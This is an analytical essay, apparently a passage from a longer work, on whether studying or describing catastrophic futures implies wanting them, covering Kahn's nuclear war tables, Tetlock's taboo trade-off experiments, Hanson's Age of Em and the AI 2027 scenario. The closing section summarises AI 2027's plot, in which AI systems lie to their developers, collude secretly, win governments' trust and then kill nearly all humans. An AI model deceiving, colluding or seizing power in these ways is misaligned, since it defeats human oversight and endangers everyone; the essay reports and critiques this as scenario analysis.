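Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, worked on what would happen if the country fought. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, reported on a study that RAND had financed privately, and concluded that a thermonuclear war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but "still" a limited one. He developed the argument in lectures at Princeton and then in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a book of more than 600 pages that sold 30,000 copies. It contains a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States":

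| American dead | Years until the economy recovers |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The country had about 180 million people at the time, so roughly one in nine would be alive in the last row. Kahn asked alongside the table whether the survivors would envy the dead, and he thought they would not. He wrote that there would be far more human tragedy than before the war, but that most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives.

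Kahn stressed that the outcomes of nuclear wars were "distinguishable". Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium from the institute Kahn co-founded, reports Kahn's view that in the early 1950s the public could hardly tell the difference between a war with 2 million dead and one with 100 million. People who regard every nuclear war as the end of everything have no reason to pay for measures that would reduce the dead from 40 million to 20 million. Kahn was surely right that the difference matters, since 20 million lives are worth saving even if another 20 million people die.

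The column of recovery times is much less reliable. Nobody had seen an industrial economy rebuild after losing a fifth of its people in a day or two, and according to a later Cato Institute analysis, strategists had greatly understated the damage a nuclear war would do to society. Kahn knew that such figures were uncertain. He defended numbers as the only way to communicate even intuitive notions accurately, and said he had carefully qualified them with words like "could" and "about". But the table, which is what people remember, has a single figure in each row.

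### Newman's attack and Kahn's reply

James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed Kahn's book in the magazine in March 1961. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* quotes his charge of "bloodthirsty irrationality" and his description of the book as "a moral tract on mass murder". Newman meant that Kahn had explained how to plan the murder, commit it, get away with it and justify it. He also professed to doubt that Kahn existed. In 1965 The New York Review of Books wrote that others would have had to invent Kahn if he had not existed, and compared him to Dr. Strangelove, the mad strategist in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film.

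Much of Newman's criticism was about tone. Kahn joked in his lectures and wrote about tens of millions of deaths in the language of an engineer. Newman's substantive objection was that an author who sorts nuclear wars into better and worse ones has already conceded that a government might fight one. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, was readier to see the need for such a book. He opened his review, *Agonising Misappraisal* (1961), by calling the refusal to think about unpleasant facts a common human weakness.

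Kahn offered *Scientific American* an article in reply, titled "Thinking about the Unthinkable". The magazine's editor, Dennis Flanagan, turned it down, saying he would rather think about how to prevent nuclear war. Kahn used the title for his next book, in 1962. It opens with forced prostitution in Victorian England, which Kahn thought lasted so long partly because respectable people couldn't discuss it openly and so couldn't organise against it. When critics complained of the "icy rationality" of places like RAND, he asked whether they would prefer a warm, human error.

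The comparison with Victorian England works as a reply to people who won't discuss nuclear war at all, but Flanagan wanted to discuss prevention. He thought that discussing survival got in the way, which is a claim about consequences that neither Victorian history nor a joke about warm errors can settle. Kahn's better reply was that prevention might fail. He thought a cataclysm was quite possible by 2000, perhaps as early as 1965, and a government that had considered only prevention would then have nothing to offer the survivors.

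### Study as a sign of willingness

Bridges and Newman both inferred a wish from a subject. Bridges thought that people who study surrender want to surrender, and Newman thought that someone who calculates how to survive a war must be at ease with having one. (Some readers later drew a similar conclusion about the economist Robin Hanson, who described a strange future without condemning it.)

A person's choice of subject is some evidence of what he wants, but how much depends on who else would choose it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of defence analysts would be willing to see their country surrender, and that 40% of those analysts would study surrender, compared with 20% of all other analysts. In a group of 1,000, 20 willing analysts and 190 unwilling ones would study it. Learning that an analyst studies surrender should therefore raise the probability that he is willing from 5%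 to about 10%, so assuming that he is willing would still be wrong about nine times in ten.

In 1958, people unwilling to surrender had plenty of reasons to be interested in the subject. The Defense Department wanted to know what would make enemies give up. An Air Force general told Phillips about the survival studies because he worried that after a surprise attack the United States would be losing ten cities for every Soviet one. People can have equally varied motives for studying Kahn's subject, since those who dread a nuclear war have at least as much reason to ask how many would survive it as those who would risk one.

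The inference from studying an outcome to wanting it is stronger when a government commissions the work, because a state that pays for detailed plans may intend to use them. But armies also plan for many things they don't want. Amrine suggested that the Pentagon might in all good faith have somebody thinking about surrender, much as earlier American planners had prepared for a British attack from Canada. Kahn's recommendations are better evidence of his attitude than his choice of subject. He wanted the country to have shelters and other civil defence, and to be able to threaten nuclear war in some crises short of a direct attack. A critic could object to those proposals without guessing how he felt about mass death.

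### Experiments on forbidden trade-offs

Psychological experiments help to explain why such suspicions come so easily. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied what they called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value, such as a human life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In one experiment participants read about a hospital administrator named Robert and judged him. The researchers varied three things:

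- **The choice.** In the taboo version Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. In the "tragic" version there was one liver and two dying boys.
- **The deliberation.** Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after much time and thought.
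- **The decision.** He either saved Johnny or chose the alternative.

Participants thought better of Robert for agonising when he had to choose between two lives, but worse of him when he had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping money for the hospital. They judged him most harshly when he thought for a long time and then kept the money, but long thought counted against him even when he saved Johnny. Just reading about a taboo choice also seemed to make people want to reaffirm their own values, for instance by volunteering for a campaign to encourage organ donation, a reaction Tetlock and colleagues called "moral cleansing". In another experiment, they found a similar reaction among Christian fundamentalists who had only contemplated alternative versions of Bible stories.

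The Senate debate fits this pattern closely. Knowland told Russell that the President didn't know the word "surrender", which presented Eisenhower as the Robert who decides at once, rather than as someone who had considered surrender and rejected it for good reasons. The White House press secretary added that the matter was too ridiculous for further comment. Senators who had done nothing wrong declared that they would rather die than surrender, which looks a good deal like moral cleansing, though they also had voters to please.

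The experiments also suggest why the same question can seem noble or obscene, depending on which values it appears to set against each other. Surrender in a nuclear war could mean giving up national freedom to save tens of millions of lives. Most people hold both sacred, so the senators could have seen the choice as tragic and worth long thought. Instead they treated it as a choice between honour and cowardice, which made any deliberation seem shameful. Kahn's table has a similar problem. It compares 20 million deaths with 40 million, which weighs lives against lives, but it also lists the deaths beside the number of years the economy would need to recover. That comes close to the kind of pairing that outraged Tetlock's participants.

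None of this shows that the outrage was justified, but such outrage isn't always foolish. If a friend spends an evening working out how much money he would want for betraying you, you learn something about him even if he decides against it. Robert's hesitation might show that the money tempted him. An analyst's job is to find out what would happen, so his long hours are little evidence of temptation. The hospital's other needs presumably included other patients, some of whom a million dollars might have saved. An administrator who never thinks about that could cause more deaths than he prevents. The experiments were limited to short invented stories, none of which concerned research on war. They also combined thinking for a long time with finding the decision difficult, so they can't show which one people disliked.

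### Resolve and what an enemy learns

Russell's main argument was that a country which had planned for surrender would fight less well, whatever anyone secretly wished. This is possible, since troops who know the conditions for surrender may be quicker to decide that they have been met. But his historical evidence, that no nation with a surrender plan ever won a war, is weak. It would be informative only if nations without such plans usually won, and about half of them must have lost. Nobody supposes that France had a plan to surrender when it went to war in 1939, yet the German invasion of 1940 defeated it in six weeks.

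The cases in *Strategic Surrender* suggest that refusing to think about the end of a war also does harm. Kecskemeti believed that a better surrender policy might have ended the war with Japan much earlier, which would have saved lives on both sides. That is his judgement about a disputed episode, and it concerns the winners' planning more than the losers'. Still, Russell had no evidence of this kind. The Congressional Record doesn't show that the news about a surrender study weakened anyone's resolve in 1958.

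An enemy could also profit from such a study. If Soviet planners had learned that Washington would give up after losing, say, 30 million people, they would have known how much destruction to threaten. How much this would matter can be roughly worked out. Let *q* be the probability that the victim surrenders without retaliating, *G* the attacker's gain if that happens, and *H* the attacker's loss if the victim retaliates. An attacker who goes by expected value will strike only if

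*qG* > (1 − *q*)*H*, which is the same as *q* > *H*/(*G* + *H*).

If the attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from surrender, *q* has to exceed 99%. A leaked study that raised the Soviet estimate from 5% to 10% would then change nothing. Kahn made a similar point when he wrote that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of a lesser loss. But the argument is stronger if the victim can no longer retaliate effectively. Once a surprise attack had destroyed most of the American bombers, *H* might be no larger than *G*. The threshold would then drop to 50%, and a document showing where the government meant to stop could be very useful to the attacker.

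This is a good reason to keep some studies secret, but the 1958 ban applies to secret studies as well as published ones. Homer Capehart, an Indiana Republican, saw that the argument could also apply to the Senate. He said Symington was wrong to publicise the story, accused Russell of handing material to Communist propagandists, and wanted any further discussion held behind closed doors. Kahn discussed the vulnerability of American bomber bases in a book that anyone could buy. Soviet planners could presumably have found those bases without him, but American voters might not have known of the weakness and so could not have pressed for repairs. He also wanted every nuclear power to fear accidental war enough to make large sacrifices to avoid it, and an enemy that understands that risk is less dangerous.

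### Making war thinkable

Another worry is that an outcome becomes easier to choose once respectable people have discussed it. A leader who would never consider using nuclear weapons is safer than one who considers it in every crisis and has so far always decided against it, because the second leader may one day be tired, be badly advised or miscalculate. A taboo protects people by keeping leaders from considering an option at all. A scholar who presents it as an option again, with estimates of damage and recovery times, may weaken that protection even if he recommends against it.

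Kahn's critics could use some of his own arguments against him. He asked readers whether only a madman would start a thermonuclear war, or whether a country's leaders might rationally decide that it was their least bad option. He needed to ask this to understand what might tempt the Soviet Union to attack, but his answer would apply to American leaders as well. He also believed it was "almost unthinkable" that either superpower would use atomic weapons against a small country that had none, and he counted this as an existing restraint on war. If some restraints work because people don't reconsider them, then Flanagan's reluctance was more sensible than Kahn allowed.

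It is harder to tell what happened to the taboo after 1960. Kahn's book horrified many people, and the film that borrowed from it made his ideas synonymous with madness, so he may have strengthened the taboo he seemed to be attacking among the public. Officials who read him in private may have reacted differently, but nobody measured his effect on either group.

The argument also applies much less to some kinds of study than to others. Two decades after the surrender affair, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations itself asked for a description of what nuclear war would do to American and Soviet society. The resulting report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, stresses throughout that such a war would be a catastrophe. It is hard to believe that this made anyone more willing to fight one. Making surrender thinkable might even have been desirable, because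 leaders who cannot think about it may continue a war that has become pointless. Kecskemeti ended his book by warning that Americans' dislike of compromise and faith in extreme solutions could endanger their survival.

### When preparing to survive makes war likelier

The most serious charge against Kahn is that preparing to survive a nuclear war can help to cause one. The charge doesn't depend on his motives, and most of its steps come from his own theory. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguishes deterring a direct attack from using strategic threats to deter other very provocative acts. A threat to start a nuclear war over an invasion of Western Europe, for example, is hard to believe if carrying it out would mean national suicide. Shelters and evacuation plans make the threat easier to believe because the country might survive the retaliation. But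 leaders who think their country can survive may make such threats more often, and some of those threats may lead to war.

If one side evacuates its cities during a crisis, the other may conclude that an attack is coming and strike first. Kahn wrote that Soviet leaders were most likely to attack if they thought they were pre-empting an American strike, and that when both sides are vulnerable a minor crisis could set off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He concluded that the United States should not look trigger-happy. He also thought that weakness could invite an attack, so in his view preparations might make war either more or less likely.

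His table can be used to calculate how much civil defence would have to raise the risk of war to cancel out the lives it saves. Expected deaths equal the probability of war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would kill 80 million Americans, or 40 million with civil defence. Without the programme, expected deaths are 800,000 a year. With it, they fall to 400,000 if the chance of war stays at 1%, but return to 800,000 if the chance rises to 2%. At 3%, the programme adds 400,000 expected deaths a year, not counting those in other countries.

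This break-even point depends on how well the preparations work. If they would cut the toll only from 80 million to 60 million, an increase in the chance of war from 1% to 1.33% cancels the benefit. The worst case is an ineffective programme that leaders believe in, since it makes them bolder without protecting anyone. The Cato Institute analysis examined whether strategists were making this mistake about "limited" nuclear war and about crisis relocation, the policy of evacuating cities when war threatens. Kahn's optimistic recovery times therefore matter morally as well as scientifically, because if they were too optimistic, they would encourage leaders to take risks.

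Neither Kahn nor his critics could measure how much civil defence would change the chance of war, so the figures can't show who was right. But they show that the lives a survival programme would save in a war are not enough to justify it, and that a critic who worries about provocation must also consider what happens if war comes anyway.

The charge has more force against shelters and evacuations than against research. A shelter programme is visible to the enemy and changes what a government can threaten. A study might find that shelters work, or it might remove a temptation by finding that they don't, and nobody can know which beforehand. Forbidding the study would leave leaders guessing, and Kahn thought that Western governments had an almost limitless capacity for wishful thinking about military matters. But a study that also proposes a programme, as Kahn's did, is partly advocacy, and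 critics may fairly hold it responsible for what the programme would do. Kecskemeti didn't propose surrendering or preparing to surrender. To make a similar case against him, critics would have to show that his history of four old defeats made another more likely, and none of the 88 senators who voted for the ban had evidence of that.

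## Describing an unwelcome future without judging it

Kahn described nuclear war and argued for shelters in the same book. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tried to describe an unwelcome future without proposing what to do about it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines a society run by "ems", or brain emulations. Engineers would scan a human brain and run a computer model that processes signals as the brain did. The em would remember that person's life and think, argue and fall in love in much the same way. But engineers could copy it, delete it or run it a thousand times faster.

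### One assumption, hundreds of forecasts

Hanson assumes that ems exist and are cheap, then works out what standard theories, especially from economics, imply about their wages, cities, laws and marriages. When he needs a further assumption, he picks the most likely or the simplest, such as competitive markets with little regulation. He told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he describes the settled em society and skips the transition because the settled society should be easier to understand. If nobody quite knows why people do something today, such as swearing, he assumes ems will do it too.

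Hanson doesn't expect to be right about everything. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex quotes his estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that any scenario with at least a 1% chance of happening deserves its own book, and that his scenario meets that threshold.

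Hanson postpones evaluation on purpose. In passages that his fellow economist Bryan Caplan quoted on the economics site Econlib, Hanson says he looks first for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it, because people can't usefully discuss which way to push the future until they know where it would go without a push. He adds that this breaks a taboo, because once people have called something a problem for society to solve, they are allowed to discuss society's failure to solve it only to scare others into trying harder.

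### Poor ems and rich humans

Suppose a company needs a thousand programmers. It can find one excellent em and copy her a thousand times. Other excellent ems can also offer copies, undercutting each other until wages barely cover the rent on the hardware. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of that cost by the time ems copied from about 1,000 people compete for jobs. The ems might work 12 hours a day, though they would never go hungry and would spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds. Hanson grants that readers may find such wages "strange and perhaps scary". He then says it is "worth remembering" that almost all animals have lived at this level, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and as a billion people still do.

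Ordinary humans would all have to retire, because ems could do nearly any job better. Most would live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. Hanson's working estimate is that the economy would double every month, so an investor who kept pace with it would be about 4,000 times richer after a year. Even so, he writes that humans would be marginalised, as industry has marginalised foragers and subsistence farmers. The era might last only a year or two of human time, which fast ems would experience as millennia.

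Hanson's account of death may be the most disturbing part. Most ems would be copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. He thinks ems would regard the ending of such a copy as forgetting part of their lives, not as death. He told Fitch that this makes many people indignant, but that much of the objection goes away if he says the copy will retire to a slower speed. That changes the outcome as well as the wording, because a retired copy still exists.

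### Too frightening and too soothing

In a summary for Econlib, Caplan complained that Hanson had used "lurid language", telling readers that ordinary humans would be "sidelined" and earn nothing, and then wondered why they were afraid. Caplan thought the scenario, described in plain English, was very bright for humans. He compared them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling cars.

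Caplan also thought Hanson's attempts to calm readers backfired. In a longer critique on Econlib, he imagined a middle-class American parent whose child will earn a subsistence wage, and argued that the parent would feel worse on hearing that almost every animal in history has had the same fate. The two complaints are compatible, because in his view Hanson used alarming words for human wealth and comforting ones for em poverty.

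In an exchange that Caplan published on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that he had talked of marginal humans because people at his lectures had raised that worry. He said that calling a fact "worth remembering" means it may change how you think about something, not that you shouldn't worry. "It isn't my job to make readers like the age of em", he wrote. Caplan answered that Hanson routinely portrayed the em era favourably, claimed when challenged that he was merely describing it, and went back to advocating it a few days later.

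Hanson's historical comparison is true and relevant, but it shows only that subsistence wages are not strange. The reader also worries that they are scary, and most people who have lived on such wages would probably have agreed.

Hanson uses another soothing phrase when he calls it "a reasonable hope" that ems will let humans keep their property, much as workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings. Caplan calculated that if each em generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, the chance over one human year would be about 40%, assuming that about a hundred em generations fit into the year and the risk stays constant. Hanson replied that he had never meant to offer more reassurance than he could, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era. He didn't dispute the arithmetic or put a number on the hope, so a reader can't tell whether he thinks humans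 would probably survive.

### Forecasts that match the author's politics

Nikola Danaylov, who hosts a podcast about the future, read a draft three years before publication. In *Robin Hanson (part 2)* (Danaylov, 2013), he called parts of it "an extremist politics in disguise". His examples included private law enforcement, collective punishment, extra votes for faster ems and the deletion of ems who can't pay for storage. He argued that no social science could justify them, because they are ethical and political matters.

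In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson replied that this objection would rule out predicting any human choice that has a moral side. He guessed that Danaylov would have complained less about a forecast of more equality. The guess about motives may be unfair, but Hanson is right that predicting unequal votes doesn't justify them.

Alexander, who liked the book very much, made a better version of the charge, calling the book partly a manifesto. Hanson often assumes that fierce competition will push ems towards the most efficient institutions, and he then describes ems using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson helped to invent these markets and has promoted them for decades. An author who assumes that the best institutions win will forecast every institution he recommends. Not all of Hanson's forecasts match his preferences, however.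 He told Fitch, with an apology, that ems would probably be less creative than people today and more willing to submit to large organisations.

Danaylov hadn't changed his mind when the book came out. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a preamble to another interview that he signed "Socrates", he called the book the "best worst book" he had read in a long while and "an efficiency utopia". He also hoped the scenario was as unlikely as Hanson's own figure of 1 in 1,000. But Fitch gives that figure as Hanson's upper limit on the chance that the forecast is *completely* accurate. Hanson told Horgan that the scenario itself had at least a 1% chance.

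### Whether humanity gets a choice

*Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) is a friendly review written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The reviewer thought that people arguing over the details had neglected the bigger question of whether we want the future Hanson describes, and whether we can still choose another or are "just following along on a path". The review quotes Hanson's view that a "no-action baseline" can help people work out how to change what happens. Hanson admits that he offers only the beginnings of such an analysis.

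A baseline forecast assumes that nobody acts, so it can't show that action would fail. But Hanson does say that people shouldn't overestimate their ability to influence the future. He thinks strong global regulation of copying could keep wages up, but would need surveillance on a scale that is hard to manage. When Fitch suggested contracts requiring ems to leave Earth after a year and a half, Hanson said it was "just not going to work". These claims about feasibility could be correct, but they also discourage resistance, and if enough readers believed them, the forecast would become partly self-fulfilling.

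Hanson offered Fitch a comparison with farmers on the eve of the industrial revolution. A farmer who thought of his children as farmers by nature would have seen only their decline, while one who sent them to the city could hope they would succeed there. Hanson said people could likewise want their children to become ems. The comparison is much too generous, because cities eventually took in most farmers' descendants, whereas the first scans would destroy the brain and Hanson expects most em wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most successful people, or one person in 8 million in a world of 8 billion.

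Sometimes he did give advice. When Paula Klein, an editor at MIT, asked how people should prepare, he suggested that they hold assets or insurance, be ready to loosen regulation quickly so that ems could develop nearby, and consider teaching their children to emigrate to the new civilisation. In the same answer, he said that he was not advocating this world. Anyone who dreads the em era could buy the insurance, but loosening regulation would help to bring that era about.

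### Whether silence implies approval

Hanson expected people to doubt his loyalty. He told Fitch that travellers returning from foreign lands were always somewhat suspect, and that the more sympathetic they seemed to foreigners, the more their neighbours would question their "judgment or loyalty". He saw himself in the same position, as a traveller to the future. He said it was not his job to make anyone like or dislike what he had seen. But he also hoped readers might come to think the em world "not as bad as you thought maybe", which is a modest aim but still a persuasive one.

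The case for treating silence as approval starts from what people normally do. Most people would express regret when describing the ruin of their own family, so the absence of regret is evidence of the writer's attitude. The same reasoning applies to the displacement of humanity, because every human author has a stake in it, whereas an economist writing about the decline of the typewriter may have no stake in the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 writers in 100 would welcome the displacement of humanity, and that 6 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90 would describe it without giving an opinion. A silent writer would then have a 40% chance of welcoming it, compared with 10% for writers overall.

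On the other hand, a forecast has to be accurate, and expressing grief doesn't make it more so. In the example above, the probability would stay at 10%. Doctors can give a grim prognosis without adding that death is bad. If forecasters had to condemn each bad outcome they described, readers would learn which outcomes upset the forecasters but nothing more about how likely each one was. And if every writer on a subject followed a rule against stating values, readers couldn't infer anything about a writer's values from their silence.

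The second argument seems stronger the more consistently the author keeps the rule, and Hanson didn't always keep it. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson grants that readers who want to fight the em future may be true to their values, but advises them to first "try hard to see this new era" as its residents would. Alexander also noticed that Hanson drops his "professorial monotone" only once, to mock a rival forecast in which an AI rapidly improves itself and takes over the world. Because Hanson describes deleted copies and subsistence wages calmly for hundreds of pages, his mockery of this forecast makes that calm look more like acceptance.

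On Econlib in 2016, Caplan got a clearer answer by asking Hanson to rate three futures from 0 to 10. Hanson protested that he had presented himself as an expert on facts, not values, so his values should not affect anyone's view of the book. He then gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they die out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em era, and a 4.9 to an em era in which biological humans go extinct within a year. On this scale, never reaching the em era would be 30 times as great a loss as human extinction within a year of reaching it.

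Caplan was appalled, and wrote on Econlib (2016) that extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened. Hanson commented that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the future as a whole has huge value, and that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who reserve moral value for creatures made of many oxygen atoms. So Caplan had guessed Hanson's priorities roughly right. But silence isn't a reliable sign of a writer's priorities in general, and the ratings don't affect whether em wages would fall. In *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked critics to judge him on the scope and accuracy of his forecasts. Caplan expected companies to copy docile people and enslave them, so he put Hanson at the 20th percentile of social science professors for accuracy.

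### Space, omissions and the word "descendants"

Caplan's best evidence for his guess was how little space Hanson gave humans. He estimated it at 2% of the book, and said an author with no view on whether ems are conscious would have given humans about half. Hanson replied that very little happens to humans in the em era, so equal treatment would have meant a very short book. Caplan found this bizarre, since humans would become fabulously rich almost overnight, and he wanted to know what would happen to their families, politics and religion.

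Hanson could not have divided the pages between ems and humans neutrally. If a trillion ems lived at 1,000 times human speed alongside 8 billion humans, dividing the space by years of experience would have given humans about one word in 125,000, while dividing it by what most readers care about might have given them more than half. Hanson's stated aim, to show how much theory can predict about ems, is also a respectable basis. But readers who don't know the basis may take each group's share of space as a measure of how much it matters.

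Omissions can soften a description in the same way. Alexander pointed out that Hanson never mentions "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, although employers who controlled it could make ems want nothing but work. Hanson spends two pages on swearing in the em world, but wireheading would matter more to most people's judgment of that world.

Hanson's most partisan word may be "descendants". He tells readers who see no point in imagining their descendants' lives to stop reading, and by descendants he means ems. Caplan, who thinks of his descendants as biological humans, saw that this settles the disputed question in advance. Hanson defended his wording by saying that a readable book couldn't keep replacing "people" with a long phrase about machines that act like humans. That is fair, but he could have used "ems", the short word he already had.

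The publisher's description on the book's website ends its account of the em world with "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." This reports the ems' opinion, not Hanson's, and may well be accurate. But employers would mostly copy people who like to work hard and don't mind being copied, so ems would tend to be content whether or not their lives were good.

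## When a scenario is read as a recommendation

Hanson mostly left readers to guess what he wanted to happen. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, has tried to tell its readers outright in two long scenarios. It labeled *AI 2027* (April 2025) a forecast and *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) a recommendation. Many of the same people worked on both, so comparing them is a useful test of how much a label helps.

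### How the group wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. The story runs from mid-2025 to 2030, much of it month by month. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had done governance research at OpenAI, and a shorter scenario he wrote in 2021 had held up well.

The team wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and carried on until they had an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. When they reached the strangest months of 2027, they stopped to play war games. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), that in one game the players had their AIs build reliable lie detectors, which the team hadn't been thinking about until then. Leaders could use them to prove to each other that they were keeping a treaty,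 but the president also used them to test his own people for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

More than 100 people commented on a draft in December 2024. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had reviewed *The Age of Em*, then rewrote the text to make it livelier. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". The group offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. Kokotajlo told Sun that a contest for scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them very low quality.

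When the project launched, a column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), contrasted it with AI predictions written as manifestos and called it essentially rigorously researched science fiction. Kokotajlo objects to the comparison with fiction. He told Sun that most fiction writers want to entertain or prove a point, whereas his team was guessing what would happen, and Alexander's rewriting changed the style but not the events.

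The year in the title is easy to misread. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median date for the "intelligence explosion", when AIs rapidly improve AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, he might have given 10% to earlier years, 22% to 2027 and 18% to 2028, and spread the other half thinly over later years. The chance by the end of 2027 would then be 32%, so a reader who took the title to mean "probably by the end of 2027" would be wrong. Kokotajlo has kept revising his dates, most visibly in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), while the scenario keeps the old ones.

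### One beginning and two endings

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models early in 2027. Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their newest system has lied to them about research that might have exposed its real goals. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to continue.

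In the "race" ending they carry on. China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the American president turns him down. The AIs win the trust of both governments, make a secret bargain with each other, and in 2030 kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers help build systems whose reasoning people can read, and the superintelligence that follows obeys the committee. China's AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and it betrays its government in return for a share of space. By about 2030 people are settling the solar system, and most countries belong to a world government that the United States obviously controls.

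The programmer Vitalik Buterin, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), summed up the two outcomes as utopia, at least from an American perspective, and total annihilation. Alexander thought that even the good outcome, in which the AI was aligned, would by default give power to a few dozen technology magnates and officials, whose rule could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

The group wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they went back to the committee's decision and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. The race ending is therefore a forecast in the ordinary sense, while the slowdown ending is a best guess about how things would go well, if they do. Describing the whole scenario as "a forecast, not a recommendation" in an appendix title obscures this difference.

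The website's introduction states that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. A footnote, which *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reproduces, adds that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, that the team is "emphatically" not doing so, and that they hope their story does not come true. In two appendices, they say that they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, that the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, and that their real recommendations will be quite different. But in the first of these appendices, titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", they also make a very general recommendation by saying that slowing down is a better choice than racing.

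### Objections to *AI 2027*

The plot implies the same recommendation more strongly. The two endings share a beginning and differ in one committee decision, after which humanity either dies or colonises space, so readers can easily tell how the committee should have voted. This structure works well as a case for slowing down, and since the authors agree with that message, they have little reason to object when readers take it that way. But it is misleading as a case for anything more specific, because the only alternative to extinction it offers is one the authors would not choose. They could have avoided the problem by adding a third ending in which the company races and survives, or slows down and loses control anyway.

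Saffron Huang, who studies the societal effects of AI at Anthropic, made a broader complaint on social media and then in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with her friend Jessica for the magazine Reboot. She thought the authors had advertised their forecasting skill and then told one smooth, very specific story, which would make newcomers to the subject think the outcome was basically inevitable. (Experiments would have to show whether detail makes events seem more likely.) She asked why, if they hoped to be wrong, they had buried that hope in a footnote and hadn't pointed out where people could change the course of events. She also objected to drawing one line through a graph and then saying that the margin of error was very wide, because readers would already have fixed on the line. A friend of hers who works in AI safety had found the whole thing depressing.

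Her criticism of the footnote is only partly right, since the sentence about recommendations is in the introduction itself and the slowdown ending closes with a link to one of the appendices. But the authors do put what they *hope* for in a footnote, where a reader absorbed in the story can miss it. The statement of uncertainty is easy to miss too. In the text that Manuel reposted on a forum for effective altruists, the authors say in an optional note that AI's progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe.

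The charge of inevitability is harder to assess because the story does contain decisions. The American president could have accepted the pause, and the authors say December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. But the people who decide are presidents, executives and committee members. Huang found it bleak that two people changing their votes could settle the fate of the universe, and a reader who isn't on the committee learns little about what she might do. Jessica granted that the story had hidden decision points, and wanted the authors to mark each one and say what a company or government could have done differently.

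Huang relayed Kokotajlo's online reply to her. He didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that the scenario would influence events that much. He said policy recommendations would follow, and would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public discussion was better than trying to get a few powerful people to pull strings. Huang found this reasonable but thought he underestimated his influence and could have held the scenario back until the recommendations were ready.

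He agreed with Sun that a story can give an illusion of certainty, and called the probability of this exact scenario "extremely small". He proposed writing more scenarios, because people who can see several won't mistake one for the future. That would also answer the complaint about the two endings, though 15 weak contest entries don't offer much of a range.

### China, and the companies

Some readers took *AI 2027* as a warning about China, and parts of it support that reading. China steals the model, and the takeaways in the AI Futures Project's *Summary* include the claim that no American AI project is on track to be secure against theft by a nation-state by 2027. But another takeaway is that an international race will lead developers to cut corners on safety. In the race ending, China asks for a pause and America refuses, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the president there is no reason to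 stop when they are winning.

The most important known reader was Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who said he had read the paper, replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. His answer fits the fear that readers would come away thinking mainly about China. But it is weak evidence that the scenario caused the thought, since many politicians already worried about Chinese competition and Vance was answering a question about pausing, not interpreting the text. He was also interested in other responses, and Kokotajlo noticed that he wanted the Pope to get more involved in AI.

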